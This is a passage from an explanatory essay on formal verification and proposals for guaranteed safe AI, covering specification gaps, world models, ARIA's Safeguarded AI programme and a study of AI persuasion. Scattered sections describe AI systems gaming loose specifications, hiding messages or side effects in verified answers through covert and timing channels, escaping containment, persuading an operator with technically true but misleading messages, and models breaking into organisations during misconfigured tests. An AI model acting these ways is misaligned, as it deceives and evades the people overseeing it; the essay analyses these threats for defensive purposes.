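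A proof requirement can make this worse if the specification has a gap. The empty-list program is shorter than a real sorting program and much easier to prove correct against the specification, so pressure on an AI system to deliver verified code at low cost favors it. The more programs the system can search through, the more likely it is to find one that meets the specification in a way nobody intended. Because human programmers fill gaps with common sense, experience with them may understate the risk.

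### A promise about systems nobody has listed

Some requirements are hard to state because they concern everything outside the system. Engineers can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But in the 2024 LessWrong debate, one participant gave Omohundro the example of requiring that a program never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet. The participant could not see how to state that requirement, let alone prove it.

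The difficulty lies in the phrase "damages nothing elsewhere". If "elsewhere" covers every possible system, almost no useful program qualifies, because for any message a program might send, one can imagine a server that deletes its data on receiving it. If "elsewhere" covers only the systems that actually exist, K has to describe all of them, including their undiscovered bugs. The MySQL case is easier than most because a server is a formal object that somebody could copy and analyse. Extending the requirement to bodies and ecosystems needs a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings.

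Omohundro described his aim differently elsewhere in the debate. He wants to protect infrastructure so that attackers of a specified kind provably can't break specified rules. For MySQL, that would mean proving that the server keeps its data safe whatever requests arrive. This is a claim about one known program, and S can state it. This approach requires a separate proof for every receiver worth protecting, instead of one impossible proof about the sender, and it doesn't protect receivers that nobody has verified.

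### How well language models write specifications

AI systems might help by writing the specifications. Researchers have tested this mostly on small programming exercises for which a person has already written a correct specification.

VERINA, a benchmark that Zhe Ye and colleagues published in May 2025, contains 189 programming exercises in Lean. A specification counts as correct if it permits the right outputs and excludes wrong ones. In the first results, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the exercises and correct specifications for 51.0%, but proved that the code met the specification for only 3.6%. CLEVER, a benchmark published the same month with 161 exercises, is stricter because the model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. The best methods completed all of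 these steps for one exercise.

Models do much better when a person supplies the specification. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean.

These figures come from 2025 models, and AI systems have since become far better at proofs, as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Their scores for specifications have probably risen too. But these benchmarks measure how closely a model's specification agrees with one that a person has already written, for a task such as finding the largest number in a list. They don't measure whether a model can find out what the owner of a hospital system wants. Galois writes that even Claude can't tell people what to want, so the company expects progress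 to stop for lack of specifications once proofs are easy to produce and people have verified every compiler and small kernel.

Language models may be more useful as critics. Amazon's coding tool Kiro uses them to look for faults in requirements. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* calls a requirement unambiguous if two independent readers would formalise it in the same way. "The system shall remove the record" fails because one reader will take "remove" to mean erase and another will take it to mean hide. The company claims that language models can now do most of the work of finding such problems. That is a vendor's claim, but the test is sensible and takes little effort to run. It detects only ambiguity, so it misses anything that both readers leave out of their formulas.

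### Ways to check a specification

No method proves that a specification is right, but several can reveal that it is wrong.

The simplest approach is to specify less. "This program never reads memory outside its own area" is short, has an agreed meaning, and needs little domain knowledge. Young proposes something similar for robots, with hardware that limits their speed, force and reach whatever the software does. An engineer can check that an arm never pushes with more than a set force without having to define harm. But the guarantee covers only what the specification mentions, so an arm that stays within its force limit can still hand a patient the wrong pills.

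Another method is to try to prove consequences of the specification. A correct sorting specification should imply that the output is as long as the input. The ordering rule alone doesn't imply this, and trying to prove it leads to a counterexample, the empty list, which satisfies the rule for any input. One can also check whether the specification permits exactly one output for each input. The specification for the teacher's class list fails this check because it doesn't say how to order pupils with the same grade. This method works well for finding specifications that are too weak, but someone has to think of the right consequence to test.

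A specification that a computer can evaluate can be tested on examples. For a sorting program, the tester supplies correct pairs, such as the input 3, 1, 2 and the output 1, 2, 3, and then spoils the output by dropping, repeating or changing a number. A good specification accepts the correct pairs and rejects the spoiled ones. The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, wrote their specification as a program, ran it beside the real software on huge numbers of random inputs, and compared the answers. This and related tests uncovered 21 bugs, and writing proofs uncovered four more. When the two programs disagree, somebody has to decide which is right, and that decision also checks the specification.

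People who know the field can review K for errors that proofs and examples are unlikely to expose if the same person writes them all. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey, stresses that checking requirements depends heavily on such knowledge. Somebody who knew about tyres on wet runways could have questioned the A320's conditions. Writing a description formally gives reviewers something definite to question. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the pilots' manual into formal diagrams, which helped to identify ambiguities and gaps in its account of the brakes. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that formal methods are likely to be most effective at this early stage, before costly mistakes reach the code.

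Finally, a second team can write an independent version of the specification. Alastair Reid did this in 2017 for a processor specification that its maker, the chip designer Arm, had already tested extensively. He wrote short statements of what the processor should guarantee, in a form that its designers could review, and had a tool check them against the full specification. The check found twelve bugs in the specification, two of which affected security.

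People working independently still make some of the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately and tested the versions on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs, far more than independent errors would produce. The programmers had all worked from one requirements document, and some cases were hard for everyone. Similarly, if two teams at Thule had both forgotten the moon, their specifications would have agreed, and comparing them would not have revealed the omission. A second specification helps most when its author has different experience from the first author.

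## Can a formal model of the world extend proofs to physical outcomes?

Jackson's lift needed only a few sentences of domain knowledge, such as how far the car travels once the motor stops. An AI system that runs a power grid or designs medicines affects much more of the world, so a proof about its effects needs much more domain knowledge. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to write that knowledge as a world model and prove from it that harm is impossible or unlikely.

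### A bound on the probability of harm

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combined Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal for proof-checking hardware with several related ones in a general scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors. The scheme has three parts:

- The world model predicts what could happen as a result of each output of the AI system.
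- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. It proposes an action, and a gatekeeper allows it only if the verifier approves, so nobody has to prove anything about the network's billions of weights.

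Let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let M be the set of world models that the designers consider possible. For each model m in M, P_m(harm | π) is the probability that π violates the specification if m is correct. A guarantee with bound δ then means that

P_m(harm | π) ≤ δ for every m in M.

Suppose M contains three models of a chemical plant, which give a 0.1%, 0.4% and 2% chance of a leak under AI control next year. The guaranteed bound is 2%, the highest of the three. The designers could instead average the estimates, weighting each model by how plausible they think it is. With weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, the average is about 0.15%. Dalrymple and colleagues allow both methods. The average is less sensitive to a single high estimate, but its accuracy depends on the weights.

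Some uncertainty is hard to express as a probability. For example, the chance that a plant's operators will ignore an alarm may be unknown. The formal definition therefore lets a world model return several probability distributions for one action, and the verifier has to check them all.

None of this covers the possibility that every model in M is wrong. If the probability of that is at most η, the overall probability of harm is at most δ + η. With η at 5%, reducing δ from 2% to 0.001% only lowers this bound from 7% to just over 5%.

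Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a system that acts in steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the policy provably meets the specification in the model, then it meets the specification in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in a million, this bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps. But a controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, for which the bound is close to zero. A 99% bound for a full year would require an ε of about three in ten billion.

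No proof supplies ε or η, so people have to estimate them from tests and experience. The AI system's own choices can make those estimates wrong. Suppose a model is right about 999 plans out of 1,000 and badly underestimates the danger of the other one. A system that picked plans at random would pick the faulty plan about once in a thousand times. A system that searches for the plan with the best predicted result might pick it every time, because the error makes it look best. Partly for this reason, it makes sense to monitor the system as it runs, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, and to switch to a simple backup controller when observations stop matching the model.

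### Dickson's objections

Dickson made the best-known case against this programme in August 2024, in the post that started the LessWrong debate. He argued first that proofs are about symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. His example was self-driving cars. Companies have invested heavily in them and lives depend on them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers use formal methods to verify properties of the car's software and its internal models, which roughly approximate the road.

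Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge an assumption that is written down, but writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

Dickson's second objection was that the gravest threats are too complex to model, because they involve human bodies, minds and societies. Proving that a chatbot's answer will never misinform anyone, for example, would require modeling everyone who might read it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would be impossible in a world nobody could model accurately. But a guarantee requires a model that is right about every plan the gatekeeper might approve, while an attacker needs only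 one plan that works and can adjust it when something goes wrong. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network, where no human can audit it.

Third, Dickson argued that nobody could measure the initial conditions that such models require. A team at Google had needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, points out in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that only exact predictions need complete measurements. A safety proof can start from a range of possible conditions and may only have to show, for example, that a temperature stays below 50 degrees.

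Whether this works depends on whether the range shrinks or grows over time. Suppose an engineer knows an object's position to within a millimetre. After 20 steps, that uncertainty shrinks to about a millionth of a millimetre if a controller halves it at every step, but grows to more than a kilometre if it doubles instead. The proof is sound in both cases, but in the second it barely narrows down where the object is. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable where chaotic dynamics of this kind dominate.

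Finally, Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs, but to help with building models only when it was too late. Human experts have spent decades on the physics and biology involved, so he doubted that AI systems of similar ability would change much. If building the models takes a superintelligence, they will arrive after the danger they were meant to protect against. Ammann expects help much sooner, from narrow AI assistants that draft parts of a model and look for counterexamples while people check the result.

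Progress since then, such as Anthropic's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, supports both of them on proofs but gives much less evidence about models of the world. A proof checker can reject a bad proof within minutes, but rejecting a bad model of the human immune system requires data about immune systems.

### Four things to prove about a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters. Dickson doubted that anyone could prove such a machine safe. He argued that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading research group managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

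In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe. He said their proposal was for a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences and for the machine to provably make nothing else. However, the 2024 paper he co-wrote mentions synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and also includes a worked example of an AI system that determines, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Dickson's objection is strong against that example but weak against a machine restricted to an approved list.

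| Claim | What the proof needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only approved sequences | A comparison of letters | Whether the board approved the right ones |
| The machine makes no listed pathogen | A comparison of letters and a rule for variants | Unlisted pathogens, other variants, fragments that someone joins later |
| A given virus cannot enter human cells | A sound model of how proteins bind | Harm that doesn't involve entering cells |
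| No sequence the machine makes will harm anyone | A model of bodies and of what people do with the DNA | What counts as harm |

Limiting a synthesiser to an approved list of sequences requires almost no knowledge of biology, and existing methods could verify the software that enforces the list. The hardware would need the same protection from tampering as a provably compliant AI chip. Researchers often use a synthesiser because they want a new sequence, and they would have to wait for the board to approve it.

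A list of forbidden pathogens allows more research but is harder to specify. DNA encodes each amino acid in a protein with three letters, and most amino acids have several possible codes. If each had three, then 3^100 DNA sequences, or about 5 × 10^47, could encode the same protein of 100 amino acids. A rule that looks for exact matches would miss nearly all of them. The machine could instead translate every order into amino acids before comparing it with the list, and a proof could then cover all these sequences at once. The proof still wouldn't cover a protein with different amino acids and the same effect. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins in ways that some commercial screening software missed. Buyers can also order short fragments that match nothing on the list and join them later.

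Ammann proposes testing for infection without simulating a body, by comparing every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and proving that no pair lets the virus in. If the virus has 30 proteins and human cells display about 3,000, there are about 90,000 pairs to compare. Each comparison would need a model of protein binding with a proven limit on its errors. Ammann concedes that her full plan is too hard for current technology.

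The test would also reject some gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work. She would therefore permit a flagged sequence if somebody had already developed a neutralising antibody for it. Even a perfect version of the test would cover only infection. Some snake venom proteins, for example, cause harm by disrupting blood clotting, without entering any cell.

### Do the laws of physics supply the model?

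Omohundro argued in the LessWrong debate that the foundation for a world model already exists, because physicists know the laws that govern everyday life. The physicist Sean Carroll has defended this claim about the laws in detail. He argues that any undiscovered particle or force must interact too weakly, or need too much energy, to affect ordinary objects. Dalrymple and colleagues cite him to support the narrower point that the unsolved problem of quantum gravity seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. The most ambitious kind of world model they describe would be formally verified as a sound simplification of physical law. They acknowledge that this would take an immense amount of computation.

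The reply to Omohundro was that no derivation leads from these laws to the models that engineers use. An exact quantum description of 300 particles with two states each takes 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A small steel bolt has about 10^23 atoms. Engineers find out what load it can bear by testing similar bolts, and the formulas they use are based on such tests. Mathematicians have proved a few of the missing steps for idealised cases. In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma announced a derivation of standard fluid equations from Newton's laws for a thin gas of tiny hard balls, but nobody has a similar derivation for blood.

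The laws of physics can still be useful without a full derivation. Energy conservation implies that a flywheel storing 100 joules cannot deliver more than that, whatever its bearings are made of. An engineer can use such limits as secure premises in a proof, but they are usually too general to settle questions like whether a virus will infect someone.

Omohundro's later comment on Ammann's reply relies less on fundamental physics. He points out that every engineering discipline has models that make the world simple enough to work with, such as the design rules that chip makers follow. These models are a more practical foundation, but their reliability comes from experience, and Rowhammer showed that chips can behave in ways their makers' rules didn't prevent.

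### Models that allow for more than can happen

An inexact world model can still support a proof if it over-approximates the real system, meaning that it allows everything the system can do and perhaps more. Anything that holds for all behaviour in the model then holds for all real behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, since an accurate and understandable model of a human mind may be impossible.

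Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it touches a person. It travels at 2 metres per second and can stop in half a second, over a distance of half a metre. The model assumes only that people move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, so someone can come at most 1 metre closer while the robot brakes. If the robot's sensors work and it brakes whenever anyone comes within 1.5 metres, it always stops in time. The proof doesn't require predicting where people will go, because it covers every path a walking person could take.

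But somebody might run, which the model does not cover. Raising the assumed top speed to 12.5 metres per second, faster than any recorded sprinter, restores the guarantee. The robot then has to brake whenever anyone is within 6.75 metres, so in a busy warehouse it would hardly ever move. With over-approximation, each precaution usually makes the model more likely to include what actually happens but leaves the system fewer actions that it can prove safe.

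Looking far ahead makes the problem worse. If the robot had to commit to a ten-second path without being able to stop, even a walking person could reach any point within 20 metres, and the verifier would reject almost every path. Ammann describes a design that avoids this. An advanced controller runs the system, and the verifier only checks that a simple backup controller could still make it safe after the next couple of steps. For the robot, the backup is the brake. A chain of these short guarantees can cover a long run as long as a safe fallback always exists, which addresses Dickson's complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods. There is no such fallback for actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a virus.

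A cautious world model for a chatbot would have to include readers who might misunderstand or misuse almost any answer, so silence might be the only reply that could be proved harmless. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

She also discusses a capable AI system that hides a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes verification. She proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the choice among them can convey 10 bits. The remedy works for sorting a list of whole numbers, which has a single correct output, but a drug design or a business plan has a vast number of acceptable versions. One reader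 also noted that the system's response time could carry information, a side channel that the uniqueness proof doesn't cover.

### A guarantee that is not zero

Dickson wrote that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0% in the physical world, and that he would find claims about rough estimates much more reasonable. Ammann answered that there are useful guarantees between a certainty and a rough estimate. She distinguishes three kinds:

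- A proof that something never happens, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time.
- A proof that a probability is below a limit, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of getting hotter than 15°C.
- A proof that an estimate will approach the right answer as the computer runs for longer, without a firm limit on its error today.

This answers the charge that the programme's proponents promise perfection, but it also means the size of the bound matters. If a DNA synthesiser has at most a one-in-a-million chance of making a pathogen per order, and customers place a million orders a year, the guarantee still allows an average of one pathogen a year. Dickson had similarly argued that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is far less interesting than a guarantee of never producing one. Because of η, the bound can also be no better than people's confidence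 in the models.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, criticised the programme in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that nobody can reason formally about the weights of large models. Ammann largely agrees, but says that guaranteed safe AI doesn't try to. Hatfield-Dodds's other arguments, as Omohundro summarised them, were that reality is too complicated and too little known, and that AI systems restricted to being tools would lose out to less restricted ones. Omohundro replied to the last point that a powerful system could solve any problem people want solved by accepting a formal statement of it and returning a solution with a proof. That assumes people can write the formal statement, which Galois's clients often could not do.

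Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and was offered co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he complained that advocates describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but as necessary for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also thought monitoring a system as it runs was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee.

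The remark about monitoring leaves out that the guarantee holds if the world behaves as the model allows, and a monitor checks some of that condition. The complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann lists power grids, supply chains and research processes as suitable, but excludes conversation and anything that depends on what particular individuals do, which covers much of what people use AI for today. She argues that the programme is important because verified software and infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do, even if the most capable AI systems had no guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds replied that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda.

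### Where such guarantees exist

Proofs about physical motion exist for systems with few moving parts and well-understood dynamics. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues analysed ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close. Their model included both the advice and the aircraft's motion. They proved that a given instruction keeps the aircraft apart under specified conditions, and found situations in which the system's actual advice did not. The theorem assumes that the pilot responds within a certain time and with at least a certain acceleration, so it doesn't cover a pilot who ignores the advice.

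DARPA's HACMS programme tested verified software on real vehicles. Hired attackers failed to break through a helicopter's verified components, which included seL4. This showed that verification can keep intruders out of a physical machine, but nobody had proved that the helicopter would fly safely.

### What Safeguarded AI set out to prove

The largest attempt to build a demonstration for AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed. At the start, ARIA promised a gatekeeper with quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples of where teams were to use it.

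The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he had cancelled a competition to fund specialised machine learning because leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. His preferred demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

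ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world and turned the programme to cybersecurity instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, that round was meant to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper at much lower risk than through an ordinary chat interface. The plan depended on the hope that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA considers refuted.

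ARIA's stated reasons for these decisions concern the speed of AI progress, so the decisions don't show that modelling the physical world failed. But they leave Hatfield-Dodds's challenge largely unanswered. One early project went on to interview more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and build mathematical models of their processes. ARIA describes the models and the work with industrial partners, but doesn't report a proved bound on harm.

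Ammann took over as director, and her revised plan dates from May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient. It will start with software and move to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme runs until the end of 2027. By September 2026, ARIA listed some of its theory projects as closed and others as active, and was still accepting applications for cybersecurity work.

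The claims to be proved have also changed in the new plan. One suggested specification limits how much an AI system can add to the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. If a power grid has a 2% chance of a major blackout next year whatever anyone does, no proof can guarantee that a controller will keep the risk to 1%, but a proof might guarantee that the controller adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. The world model then has to describe what would happen without the AI system as well as with it. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that the tools may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct.

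Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, has become less hopeful about the timing. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported him as saying that, given the economic pressure, the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage. Dalrymple was worried because AI was advancing so fast, whereas Dickson had reached a similar conclusion about timing because he thought AI would be too slow to help with the models.

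Governments continue to fund and ask for stronger assurance. In February 2026 DARPA invited proposals for its CLARA programme. The programme attempts to integrate machine learning with automated reasoning so that proofs can support a system's conclusions (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and lists the independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation. An independent examiner could check a proof about a physical system in minutes with a small proof-checking kernel, but would need experts and measurements to judge the world model the proof relies on.

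## Which threats remain when the software does exactly what was proved?

Suppose every program met its specification. A dam's control program, for example, is proved to open the sluice gate only on an order signed with the duty engineer's key, whatever sequence of orders it receives. Someone who wants to flood the valley can't exploit a bug in the program, but they could still turn the gate's hand crank or tamper with the controller's chip, which would violate the proof's assumptions about hardware. They could also get the gate opened while people are working in the riverbed, because the specification doesn't cover anyone downstream. Or they could send the engineer a false flood warning so that she signs the order herself, and the controller would follow its specification throughout.

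In practice most programs have no proof, so the attacker could also target the laptop that holds the engineer's key, which may run unverified software, or another dam, whose owner may never have installed the verified controller.

### One layer of defence among several

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, separates attacks that exploit a difference between a program and its specification from attacks that exploit a difference between the specification and the world. A proof rules out the first kind for the program it covers, so attackers have to use side channels or the second kind. Dougherty therefore treats proof as one part of defence in depth, the use of several imperfect protections so that one may stop what another lets through. A verified module may have no flaws of the kind its proof covers, but the system around it still has many.

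He wants to verify the infrastructure that an AI system would have to get through, such as SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. He isn't trying to prove that an AI system has good values, or anything about a large model's weights. If a model escaped from its developer, a well-protected power grid would make it harder for the model to seize control of anything important. He also proposes a "box" that runs an AI system's code only if the code comes with a proof that it meets a specification written by the people in charge. He thinks a superintelligence could probably still get out through a side channel, but he is betting that AI systems will become extremely good at writing proofs before they become that dangerous, so the box would be useful in the meantime.

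According to Dougherty, Omohundro would rather try to close the specification gap than fully accept defence in depth. The disagreement matters in practice because an operator who believes a proof is enough may spend less on guards, monitoring and backups. Rowhammer and KRACK both violated assumptions that experts had considered safe, which favours Dougherty's position.

### Five kinds of remaining threat

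| Threat | Assumption it breaks | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access and hardware faults | The machine behaves like its model and nobody tampers with it | Redundancy, error correction, tamper sensors, locked rooms |
| Properties the specification omits | The specification mentions everything that matters | Review by people who know the field, hired attackers, monitoring |
| Unverified systems that the verified one touches | Whatever sends it data or acts on its output is safe | Verifying those systems too, or cutting the connection |
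| People who are deceived or coerced | Those with authority are well informed and free to refuse | A second approver, delays, independent sources of information |
| Actors who never use the verified systems | Everyone who could do the harm is subject to the proof | Protecting the targets, controls on hardware, law enforcement |

Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions by who can keep them true. Operators control some, such as the system's configuration. Others concern what attackers can do, and developers may be tempted to assume a weaker attacker to make a proof easier. Others concern facts that nobody involved controls, such as whether the hardware performs as its manufacturer promises.

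An operator can lose a guarantee without any attack. One of seL4's confidentiality proofs holds only if operators disable interrupts from devices, so programs have to keep checking each device for activity. If an operator turns interrupts back on to make the system faster, the proof no longer applies. Changes made to enable a proof can also create new vulnerabilities. seL4's developers added a special scheduler so they could prove that programs don't leak information through stored data, but noted that it might create new leaks through timing.

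People can also be wrong about where a system is running. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in which an assumption about the test environment was false.

Unverified software remains a threat because a verified program can do its job perfectly and still pass something harmful to it. For example, a mail server that provably delivers every attachment unchanged will deliver a malicious document unchanged to an unverified document reader. The overflow in the runtime beneath lean-zip was also a flaw in unverified software that a verified program worked with.

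A proof has no effect on people who don't use the verified system. Suppose 100 organisations run powerful AI systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 63%. If 95 of them adopt a gatekeeper that removes their risk entirely, the chance falls to 4.9%, assuming the other five are no more dangerous than the rest. But organisations that refuse a gatekeeper may be more reckless than average, and some may want to do harm. If each of the five has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 67%.

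### Attacks on people

The duty engineer's signature is valid whether she signs freely, under threat or by mistake. A second approver or a compulsory delay makes coercion harder, since the attacker must threaten two people or keep up the threat for longer. Deception takes less effort than coercion, and researchers now have good evidence on how well AI systems persuade people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a conversation with an AI system or a human, without telling them which. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Afterwards participants rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the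 change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. The AI systems were also better at winning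 over opponents. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The AI systems' lead seems to come from how much information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

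The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and that a friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive than the humans in their study.

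None of the participants was guarding anything. An engineer at a dam has training, written procedures and far more to lose than a pound, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often she would give in. But they suggest that an attacker wouldn't need a rare talent for persuasion, because a widely available AI system is more persuasive than the best human debaters. The fading of the effect is also less reassuring here than in politics, because the engineer has to stay convinced only until she signs, rather than until election day, as voters do.

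### Why a message can follow every rule and still mislead

A verified gatekeeper could check every message that an AI assistant sends to the engineer. Suppose it requires each statement about water levels to match the sensor records. Ten gauges measure the river above the dam. Nine show normal levels, but the tenth, at the bridge, is faulty and shows a flood. The assistant writes, "The gauge at the bridge reads 4.2 metres, and the flood level is 4 metres." Both statements are correct, so the gatekeeper lets the message through, and the engineer opens the gate.

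Another rule could require the assistant to report all ten gauges, but the assistant could then put the nine normal readings in the middle of a long report about rainfall, downstream damage and past floods. A rule about length might stop that, but the assistant could still choose which comparison to put first. Whether a message misleads depends on what its reader already believes and what she will do next. For example, the message about the bridge wouldn't fool an engineer who knew that the gauge was broken. A specification that rules out misleading messages would therefore need the model of the reader that Dickson considered out of reach.

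Checking each claim by hand is not a realistic defence either. If an AI system makes 37 claims in 14 minutes and the engineer needs two minutes to check each one, she will finish after an hour and a quarter, by which time a real flood would have arrived.

A formal specification can cover some of the risk, though. A gatekeeper could limit an assistant to about 50 words every 90 seconds, and existing methods could prove that it always enforces this limit. In the experiment, a similar limit reduced the AI systems' persuasive effect from about 14 points to just under 10. That removes their advantage over the best humans but leaves them as persuasive as a coached debating champion. The limit also makes them less useful to everyone who wants a full answer.

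A second approver helps most if they have their own sources of information. Like two proof checkers that share a bug, two people who read the same false report from an assistant are likely to make the same mistake.

### How much risk the assumptions leave

Let A be the statement that all of a proof's assumptions are true. The probability of failure is

P(failure) = P(failure | A) × P(A) + P(failure | not A) × P(not A).

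The vertical bar means "given that". The proof rules out failure when A is true, so the first product is 0. In the second product, P(failure | not A) can't be more than 1. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(not A).

Suppose a proof rests on ten independent assumptions, each 99% certain. All ten are true with probability 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the probability of failure can be as high as 9.6%. If the assumptions aren't independent, this upper limit can be anywhere from 1%, when they all fail together, to 10%, when no two ever fail together. Reducing the 9.6% to 0.1% would require about 99.99% certainty in each assumption.

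The true risk may be much lower, because a false assumption doesn't always cause harm. A flipped bit in the dam's controller might affect only a log file. If one in twenty false assumptions caused harm, the estimate would fall from 9.6% to about 0.5%.

The weak point in such calculations is the percentages, which Murray and van Oorschot doubt anyone can estimate reliably without a lot of data. Nobody has good figures, for instance, for how often a specification omits something vital or how often a duty engineer believes a false warning.

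### What perfect software would have saved on Mars

Dickson used Mars missions to show how much risk lies outside the software. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. Dickson wrote that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

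His source, *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), counts 33 failed and 33 successful probes launched since 1960, which confirms his figure of half. Its table lists 35 lost craft, two more than that count of failures, and attributes 6 of them (17%) to two kinds of software failure, at about 9% each. If perfect software had saved all six, 27 of the 66 probes would have failed instead of 33, lowering the failure rate from 50% to 41%.

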